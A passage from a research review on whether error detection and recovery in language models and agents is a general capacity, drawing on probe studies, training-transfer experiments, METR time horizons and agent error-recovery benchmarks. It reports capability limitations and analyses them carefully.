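Other researchers have looked for activity that indicates whether an answer is correct. They usually train a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its answer is right. The method resembles the one Davidson and colleagues used with electrodes.

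Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the answers that reasoning models reach partway through a chain of thought. The probes predicted well which of these answers were correct. When the researchers stopped the model as soon as a probe gave a high probability that its answer was correct, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The models had evidently kept reasoning after their activations already contained good evidence that the answer was right.

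Models can also fail to use such evidence when they are wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models answer the same question many times and used a probe to choose among the answers. The probe sometimes picked the correct answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one, so the model contained information about the correct answer that did not reliably determine what it wrote.

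Orgad and colleagues also tested their probes across datasets. A probe trained on one kind of question often failed on another, and worked mainly when both kinds needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers concluded that models encode whether an answer is true in several ways rather than in one universal way.

Cencerrado, Padrés and colleagues (2025) found a wider but still limited signal in *No Answer Needed*. They applied probes to the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after the model had processed a question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the model would answer other sets of factual questions correctly, but did much worse on mathematical reasoning. The probes probably measured something like the sense of difficulty that may explain part of people's metacognition. They can't have detected a noticed error,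 because the model had not yet answered.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced how four small models check simple worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The models relied heavily on components that compare the numbers in the solution with one another. This check can catch a solution that calculates 13 and then gives 12 as its answer, but it is of little use if the solution gives the wrong number, 12, both times. The models computed the sum themselves mainly in layers after those that did the checking, so they could have the information needed to find an error too late for the check to use it.

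The probes in these studies often fail when the domain changes, which is hard to reconcile with a pure single-capacity view. But a failed probe is weak evidence that two domains have nothing in common, because it may have learned some feature of its training questions, such as their format, and missed a more general signal. Most of these studies also used small or medium-sized open models, so the signals in the strongest current models may be more general.

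### What a shared signal proves

A brain signal that carries over between tasks shows that the tasks share some activity, but it has not been shown that people need that activity to notice their errors. Researchers can't switch off the Pe in the dot task and see whether people stop doubting their answers about tones. Brain injury is the closest substitute, but it usually affects much more than one signal.

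A direction in a model that carries over between domains has the same limitation if researchers only read it with a probe. In a model, though, they could remove a direction that signals errors in programs and see whether the model also misses more errors in contracts. They would have to check that the model could still write programs and read contracts as well as before, because removing something useful for all reasoning would also make it miss more errors in both.

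Even if the model did miss more errors in both domains, that would show only that detection is general. Diagnosis and repair could still depend on separate abilities in each domain. Suppose an agent notices 60% of its errors in every domain, and can repair 90% of those it notices in programs but only 20% of those it notices in contracts. It would recover from 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of its errors in programs and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% in contracts. If training raised detection to 90% everywhere, the rates would rise to 81% and 18%. Both rates improve by half, but the agent still can't fix most of its errors in contracts, though it would notice many more of them and could stop and ask a person for help.

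## Whether training in one domain improves error correction in another

When people practise one executive function, they get better at similar tests but at little else. Training transfers more widely in language models, mainly between domains that need similar reasoning, such as maths and programming. However, most studies of models measure only how many tasks a model completes, which doesn't show whether it has become better at correcting errors. The few studies that examine error handling directly suggest that models readily learn to check their work, but that what they learn from particular failures rarely helps on new tasks.

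### Training people

Researchers usually report the effect of training as

g = (average score of the trained group − average score of the control group) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve and g is 0.8, the average trained person does better than 79% of the control group. The figure is 62% for a g of 0.3 and 54% for a g of 0.1.

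In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 87 studies of working memory training. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, they found an effect size (g) of about 0.8 on tasks nearly identical to the trained ones and 0.3 on other tests of working memory. The effect averaged less than 0.1 across measures of nonverbal ability, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

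Even the small effects depend partly on the control group. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports an effect of 0.10 on adults' nonverbal ability when the control group did another activity and 0.20 when it did nothing. People who expect to improve may try harder on the final test, which would explain part of the difference. The five largest effects in studies with active control groups came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose, and there is no obvious reason for a control group to get worse.

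Some of this training lasted only 10 or 12 hours in total, which may be too little to change a stable ability. This makes the lack of far transfer weaker evidence against the single-capacity view.

Training in other executive functions has had similar results. *Transfer of the EFE-5 Executive Function Intervention Program* notes that a 2019 meta-analysis by Kassai and colleagues defined near transfer as improvement in the trained component. For example, practice in inhibition that improved performance on a new inhibition test would count. If executive functions depend on a single capacity, such practice should also improve updating and shifting. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, of which ten found near transfer and only four found far transfer. It defines far transfer broadly, covering untrained executive functions, schoolwork and control of emotions.

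*Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children's brains* describes a direct test with more than 200 children. A year after training in inhibition, the trained children had not gained reliably more than the control group in memory span, cognitive flexibility or preparing for a response. The data were three to seven times as likely if the training had made no difference as if it had made one.

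Other meta-analyses have mostly found similar results. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet's *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* analysed 50 studies of a commercial working memory programme and found far transfer close to zero. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* found lasting far transfer of 0.02 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.29) in people with mild cognitive impairment.

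*Cognitive Training During Midlife* is an exception. It reports an overall effect size of 0.48 for improvement in executive function, and 0.84 for far transfer alone. But the control groups had either no training or a non-cognitive activity, and results varied greatly between studies. The larger effect for far transfer is also a reason for doubt, because transfer should weaken as tests become less like the training.

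Teaching a strategy may work better than practice alone. *The First Digital Strategy-Based Method for Training of Executive Functions* suggests that many programmes fail to produce far transfer because people repeat exercises without learning how to apply the skill elsewhere. Research on the programming language Logo supports this. Students in two Logo courses did not discover effective ways of debugging for themselves, but after explicit lessons in the steps of debugging, students could also find and fix errors outside programming. They may have carried over a procedure, such as following the instructions until the result first goes wrong, which works for a recipe as well as a program. A general procedure for locating errors fits the component view and doesn't require a stronger general capacity for sensing them.

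### What a higher score can mean

A model that does better in one domain after training in another may check its work more often, judge more accurately what is wrong with it, or make fewer errors to begin with. Its final score doesn't show which of these has improved, and they may not transfer equally well. For example, a habit of checking, like the one that adding "Wait" triggered in Tsui's experiments, could spread to every domain even if the knowledge needed to judge an answer does not.

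### Checking as a habit

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues trained models to correct their own answers using a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. DeepSeek then trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the model developed a habit of searching and backtracking. But some models gain much more from this kind of training than others.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why the same training improves some models more than others. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

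Before training, Qwen verified its results and backtracked from failing approaches more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows that habit in successful attempts. They therefore primed Llama with worked examples that contained backtracking, alone or with other habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

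The researchers varied the examples to find out what had helped:

- Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers.
- Examples with an empty chain of thought, or with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, left Llama at about 30–35%.

The gain therefore didn't come from copying correct solutions or writing more text. When the examples contained all four habits studied, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards from the target.

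This is good evidence that a habit of checking can matter separately from knowing the answers. It is much weaker evidence about transfer, because most of the examples were Countdown problems. In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on general maths text selected for these habits, which also let Llama match Qwen's improvement. The habits evidently carried over from maths text to a number puzzle, but the two are closely related.

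Errors are also easy to recognise in Countdown, since the model only has to check whether a sum equals the target. A model that checks a legal contract just as often may still not recognise a bad clause. The results fit the finding that reasoning training makes models respond to a backtracking direction they already had, which would mean the habit takes little training to teach.

### From one subject to another

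*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the general task ability of 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in maths, programming and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

One programming model strongly affects both averages. It gained 30.12 points in its own domain and lost 23.31 points in others. If all models are weighted equally, leaving this one out reduces the average gain to 1.3 points and the average loss to 2.0.

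These models' developers had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in maths, one in programming and one in knowledge-heavy fields. Training in maths helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy fields. Training in those fields helped with maths and programming, but training in one knowledge-heavy field did not reliably help with another.

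Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer when tasks call for similar reasoning. Missing knowledge could also explain some of the pattern. If a small model's errors in law come mostly from facts it never learned, checking more often won't fix them, so a general improvement in checking would barely raise its legal scores.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found much wider transfer. In each version of the experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on either 5,000 maths problems or 5,000 open-ended requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, which scores whole responses according to what people tend to prefer. The table gives accuracy for maths and programming and, for open-ended requests, the share of comparisons that the model won against a reference model.

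| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, program checks answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on open-ended requests improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to prefer correct reasoning. Transfer in the other direction was weaker but still large. Maths training with checked answers improved AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as training on open-ended requests did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much.

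Differences in the starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Yin and colleagues' base model had never learned to respond well to requests, so almost any training could bring out abilities it already had. Hu and colleagues excluded such models. Seven of their 18 comparisons, and their main controlled experiment, started from models that had already learned from R1's reasoning, which contains a lot of checking. If checking is a general habit that a model needs to learn only once, later training in a single domain would add little to it.

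Neither study tested this explanation, because neither scored errors and repairs separately. Yin and colleagues classified wrong answers in maths and found fewer reasoning errors after each of the four kinds of training they examined. But a correct final answer doesn't show whether the model avoided an error or repaired one.

### From one environment to another

A new environment gives an agent different actions and feedback as well as a different subject. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text-based environments, then tested them in all five. The table shows the changes in their scores, in percentage points.

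| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other environments | 7B, same environment | 7B, other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
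| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

The average gain in other environments was only 7% to 8% of the gain in the training environment, but gains were larger when the two environments were similar. For example, after training in SearchQA, the 7B model gained 18.5 points in online shopping, which also depends on choosing good search terms.

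After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, while the 3B model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same kind of training. Xi and colleagues attribute the 7B model's drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which teaches the agent to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model improved.

Transfer is much stronger when only the difficulty changes. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on easier shopping tasks, and its score on harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a 1.5B model on text adventures with eight rooms and three objects. Its success rate in games with eight rooms and 12 objects rose from 3% to 51%, as high as after training on those games directly. Training with two rooms and 12 objects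 raised it only to 27%, so even within one type of game, transfer depended on what the model had practised.

Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained an 8B model on easier programming tasks and found gains of 4.8 points on medium tasks and 3.6 on hard ones. They attribute the gains to reusable behaviours such as error correction and keeping track of the task's state. However, they measured how well the finished code passed its tests, so the model may simply have written better code at the first attempt.

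Xi and colleagues come closer to examining error-handling. They had a language model classify the agents' failures and found that in every setting, including the environment where the agent had trained, more than 10% involved "confirmation bias", in which an agent was overconfident and neglected to verify its assumptions. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee that agents will reliably check their assumptions. However, the analysis compares familiar with unfamiliar environments, so it doesn't show whether training made the problem better or worse.

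Xi and colleagues also describe one case of recovery. An agent trained in SearchQA failed at first, then made its searches more specific and found the answer, while an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search on the same question. One case is weak evidence, but it illustrates how replanning can depend on knowing what else to try. The feedback an environment gives also matters. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which reveals an error but gives no clue to its cause. Xi and colleagues think this helps explain why skills from other environments transferred poorly to ALFWorld.

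An agent can become broadly capable without much transfer if developers train it in many environments. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained in WebShop, a shopping environment, scored 86.5 there, and still scored 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. An agent that handles errors well in many domains may therefore have learned to do so separately in each one.

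A better test of transfer would train one part of error-handling and measure that same part elsewhere. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to this. It identifies the missing abilities behind an agent's failures, such as verifying a condition before starting a multi-step task, and creates a practice environment for each. On a second tool-use benchmark, an agent trained this way got one more perfect score than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its average similarity score was 0.052 higher. This advantage is small, and the practice also covered abilities unrelated to error correction.

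The controlled experiments by Gandhi, Hu, Yin, Xi, Wang and their colleagues all used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models. Xi and colleagues found about equal transfer in their two models, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

### Lessons stored from failures

Agents can also learn without changing their parameters, by writing notes on past attempts and reading them before each new attempt. The notes show directly whether the agent has worked out what went wrong.

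*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on household tasks, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. Each agent worked through tasks that its model had failed three times in a row. It updated its stored lessons only after failures, without seeing scores or correct solutions. The researchers compared three ways of storing these lessons: a searchable memory, a document of instructions, and guidance built into the harness.

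After updating their notes, agents solved some of the tasks they had just failed. They rarely improved on new tasks in the same environment and sometimes got worse, even when the researchers extended the sequence to 800 tasks. Some of the successes on retried tasks may have been luck. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail it three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt without having learned anything.

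Many of the lessons were wrong. Zhao and colleagues reviewed updates by hand and found four kinds of flaw. The table gives the range for each flaw across household tasks, customer service and shopping, for the two models they reviewed with harness guidance. One update could have several flaws.

| Flaw in the lesson | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a harmful action as a success | Recommending an exhaustive search that used up the agent's budget | 28–30% | 20–32% |
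| Blames the wrong cause | Taking filters on the wrong page as proof that it was the right page | 32–44% | 25–39% |
| Overstates what happened | Turning advice to go back before a new search into a rule to always go back | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Gives harmful instructions | Giving up after three failed explanations when repairs were still available | 33–37% | 23–27% |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually made fewer of these errors but still blamed the wrong cause in a quarter or more of its updates. But correct diagnosis wasn't enough. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons they had verified, agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks in all five set-ups, but in four of them they did no better on new tasks than with no notes. The correct lessons were too closely tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task.

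Notes from successful attempts helped more with new tasks than notes from failures, even when agents could see scores or investigate a failure further. A successful attempt provides a whole procedure to reuse, whereas a failure may rule out only one of many wrong actions. The advantage of successes therefore looks more like a gain in task ability than in error correction.

*BenchTrace* (2026) separates judging a past failure from avoiding it later. The researchers collected 1,821 records of agents' attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures and travel planning. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B correctly answered that an attempt had room for improvement about 94–95% of the time. This is weak evidence that they can detect failures, because the researchers had chosen records that contained failures, and a model that always answered yes would have done at least as well. The models detected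 a failure, found roughly where it happened and explained its cause in fewer than 30% of the records. They most often failed at diagnosis.

The researchers then gave agents the chance to repeat an earlier failure. Agents that had detected, located and diagnosed the failure correctly avoided repeating it 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other agents. The published figures also imply that agents that had located the failure correctly but misdiagnosed its cause avoided repeating it only about 21% of the time. Those that had not located it correctly avoided repeating it 40% of the time. Misdiagnosing a correctly located failure may be worse than having no useful lesson, although failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easier to avoid.

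Lessons helped less the more the new situation differed from the original one. In the text adventures, scores were highest when the agent faced the same situation again, lower in another attempt at the same subtask, and lowest in a different subtask. When tested on a different subtask immediately after storing a lesson, agents scored lower with every note-keeping method than with no notes. The agents sometimes avoided the specific failure but applied the lesson too rigidly. They also forgot lessons as they stored more episodes.

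These two studies isolate the skill of diagnosing errors but don't train it, so they leave open whether training a model to diagnose failures in programs would also improve its diagnoses of errors in contracts. They do show that even a correct diagnosis in one task may help little in the next.

Better-written lessons can transfer more widely. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) reports that curated descriptions of useful abilities transferred reliably between model families, while no automatic method of learning from experience produced gains in every setting. Agents seem better at using a good lesson than at writing one, just as many models can correct an error once someone shows them where it is.

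## How agents recover from errors during long tasks

Records of agents working on long tasks show how the agents respond to errors that researchers didn't plant. In these records, newer models repeat failed actions less than older ones did and often recover from their own errors within a few steps. But recovery from one kind of error poorly predicts recovery from another. Researchers have also tried to infer recovery from how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but this can't establish whether agents recover, because an agent that never corrects its errors could produce the same pattern.

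### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The tasks take people from a second to 30 hours. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the average time (geometric mean) taken by the people who succeeded at it.

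Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program finds the values of h and b that best fit the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

This is the curve METR later used to compare domains, written for success instead of failure, with b as the slope. METR assumed a slope in that comparison equivalent to b = 0.87, at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar ratio, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

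METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

### Fewer repeated mistakes

Models' time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth partly to models adapting better to mistakes, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better tool use. For evidence, they read a random sample of failed runs by GPT-4 1106 (2023) and o1 (2024) and assigned each failure one main cause.

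| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeating a failed action caused 39% of the older model's failures but only 6% of the newer model's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one transcript, a version of GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a program, tried many times to fix the resulting error, and gave up. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck for a while after adding code in the wrong place and then damaging the file with a series of small edits, but it eventually changed its approach and rewrote the whole file.

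However, the two models in the table used different harnesses. GPT-4's harness carried out the one command the model wrote. The harness for o1 had the model propose six possible actions, three of which deliberately ignored its current plan, then rate them all, and carried out the highest-rated one. This would make any model less likely to repeat itself. Kwa and colleagues gave o1 a different harness because o1 seemed to have trouble responding to feedback and acting as an agent, so the table probably overstates how much the model itself had improved.

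The table also doesn't show that o1 was better at checking its work. Half of its failures came from abandoning a task too early, a category that includes submitting a solution without checking it. Some of this may be because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

Both old and new models did worse on tasks that gave no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden function while limiting how often they tested it. Agents also rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, a file in the agent's workspace described how to use a service, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error message. An agent like this may look good at recovering from errors even though it could have avoided many of them.

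### The latest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the update added much longer ones.

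The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

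Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such tasks because developers can't quickly and automatically check whether an answer is good.

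This gap would make sense if agents depend on their surroundings to reveal their errors, since a bad research idea doesn't produce an error message the way a crashing program does. But a model could also fail at research tasks because its ideas are poor, even if it judges them as well as anyone could with the same knowledge. The results don't separate these two explanations. Agents can also complete longer software tasks than before, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recovering from errors.

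### Errors that agents made by themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on natural errors. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. Three models did desktop tasks, such as browsing, editing documents and moving information between applications. A fourth, GPT-5, did web tasks through a different harness.

For each error, the annotators recorded when it began, when the agent first showed that it had recognised the error, and when it recovered. In one run, the agent clicked the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field on an airline's website, and typed "SEA" into the address bar at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8. To count as recovered, an agent had to remove the error or the obstacle it caused, but it didn't have to complete the task.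 Two language models labelled every run independently, and three researchers then checked every label, although they could see what the models had written.

Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The counts also show how often each model made errors.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
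| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrecovered as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made 1.9 times fewer errors per run, and the share it failed to recover from was 1.6 times smaller. Better recovery therefore accounts for a substantial part of the improvement, but making fewer errors accounts for somewhat more. When Duan and colleagues compared only tasks on which all three desktop models had made errors, Sonnet 4.5 still had a higher recovery rate than 3.7 Sonnet (64.4% versus 43.8%).

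The difference between desktop and web tasks is much harder to interpret, because the model and the harness also differed. Annotators had screenshots only for the desktop tasks, so they may have missed some recoveries on the web tasks. The lower recovery rate on web tasks is therefore not good evidence that agents recover badly on them.

Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the longest took 78. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to recovery varied more. These times come only from errors that agents eventually fixed, so they don't measure how long other errors went unnoticed.

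In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after it already knows that only one of the products fits the budget. It eventually picks the right one without any sign that it noticed the repetition. Some agents may have recognised an error without writing it down. But in Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku also corrected answers that it had not called wrong, so a recovery is not proof of detection in either setting.

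### Whether one recovery helps with the next

Runs with several errors offer a test of whether error recovery is a general capacity. Duan and colleagues examined all 613 cases in which an agent recovered from one error and then made another. Agents recovered from the second error 76.0% of the time when it was the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong field again, and 47.5% of the time when it was a different type.

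Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. There is a simpler explanation, which is that some types of error are easier to fix than others. Suppose agents recover from half of the error types 86% of the time and from the other half 14% of the time, and never learn anything during a run. Errors that an agent has just recovered from would then mostly be of the easy types:

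chance of recovering from another error of the same type = (0.86² + 0.14²) / (0.86 + 0.14) = 0.76

The chance for a randomly chosen different type would be about 50%. This imaginary agent comes close to both observed figures without carrying anything over from the first error to the second. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that types of error may differ in difficulty, but only as a possible influence on how long recoveries took. A better comparison would be with second errors of the same type that followed an error the agent had *not* recovered from.

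The figure for different error types is more informative. It is close to the overall recovery rate of 51.7%, so an agent that had just recovered from one error was about as likely as usual to recover from an unrelated one. This counts against the idea that agents learn a general lesson about handling errors during a run. It is weaker evidence against a stable general capacity, which needn't change from one run to the next. Later errors also leave less time to recover before the run ends, and runs with many errors contribute many pairs.

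Another result suggests that different models recover on different tasks. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks on which all three desktop models made errors and at least one model recovered from all of its errors. All three recovered fully on only 7.8% of these tasks, and exactly one did so on 52.9%.

Chance alone could produce such a small overlap. If each model had an independent 40% chance of recovering from all its errors on any task, all three would do so on 0.4³ = 6.4% of tasks, and at least one would do so on 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. Of the tasks where at least one model recovered, all three would recover on 6.4 / 78.4 = 8%, and exactly one would recover on 55%. Both percentages are very close to the real figures. The models may therefore have no particular strengths, and three runs by the same model might overlap just as little. The result does suggest that recovery in these tasks depended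 less than one might expect on difficulties common to all three models. The models also made different errors on the same tasks, which would reduce the overlap too.

Whether an agent will recover can be partly predicted at the moment of the error. Duan and colleagues built a program that took as input the goal, the identity of the model and up to five steps before the error. It correctly predicted whether the agent would recover 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The kind of error and its circumstances evidently matter, as we would expect under both the component and domain-bound views.

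Recovery was also associated with success on the whole task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. One unresolved error may be enough to make a task fail, but the association could also arise because easy tasks tend to have more recoveries and more successes.

All four models in ReInBench are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current recovery rates may be higher. Small models probably recover less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps on tasks that required several rounds of tool use.

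### Noticing an error but failing anyway

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs in which an agent had made at least one mistake. In 69.5% of them, the agent never recovered well enough to solve the task, and in 38.5% its reasoning never mentioned the error. So in at least 31% of the runs, the agent mentioned the error at some point but still failed, which shows that detecting an error was not enough to recover from it.

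In 72.6% of the runs, the agent kept acting without correcting the error. If one weakness caused all three problems (not recovering, not mentioning the error, and continuing without correcting it), they should occur together more often than they would by chance. If the problems were independent, all three would occur together in 0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726 = 19% of runs, but they did so in only 13.7%, which fits the single-capacity view poorly. This comparison calls for caution because agents may not mention harmless errors, which would make unmentioned errors more common in successful runs. Also, language models made these judgments, and the three percentages may not all refer to exactly the same runs.

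The first mistake in a run often differed in kind from the ones that followed. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while wrong actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. An agent that fixes a wrong action may therefore leave the faulty plan behind it in place, as the traveller would if she kept finding new platforms for trains that don't run on weekdays. To recover, the agent has to trace the error back to the plan.

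### A constant hazard rate

Success rates at different task lengths might reveal recovery without anyone having to label errors. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. Success would then decline in the same way as a radioactive material:

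success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

If a long task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any of them ruined the whole task, the hazard rate would be constant. Ord therefore took the good fit of a constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

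People seemed to follow a different curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of 0.5⁸ = 0.4% on 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but this halves the rate each time the task length doubles, whereas a constant hazard would halve it every 1.5 hours.) The testers' actual success rate on 12-hour tasks was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failed subtasks, but also that the curve might be an artefact of combining people of different ability.

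### A falling hazard rate

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton re-analysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

success rate = e^(−(t / s)^κ)

hazard rate = (κ / s) × (t / s)^(κ − 1)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes as a task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula becomes Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for an ageing machine. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls; at κ = 0.6, for example, it drops by 24% each time the distance into the task doubles.

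Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. It had no clear relationship with model size. The next table shows what such values would mean for three agents, each with a horizon of one hour.

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
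| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low κ is therefore not simply better. It goes with more success on long tasks and less on short ones.

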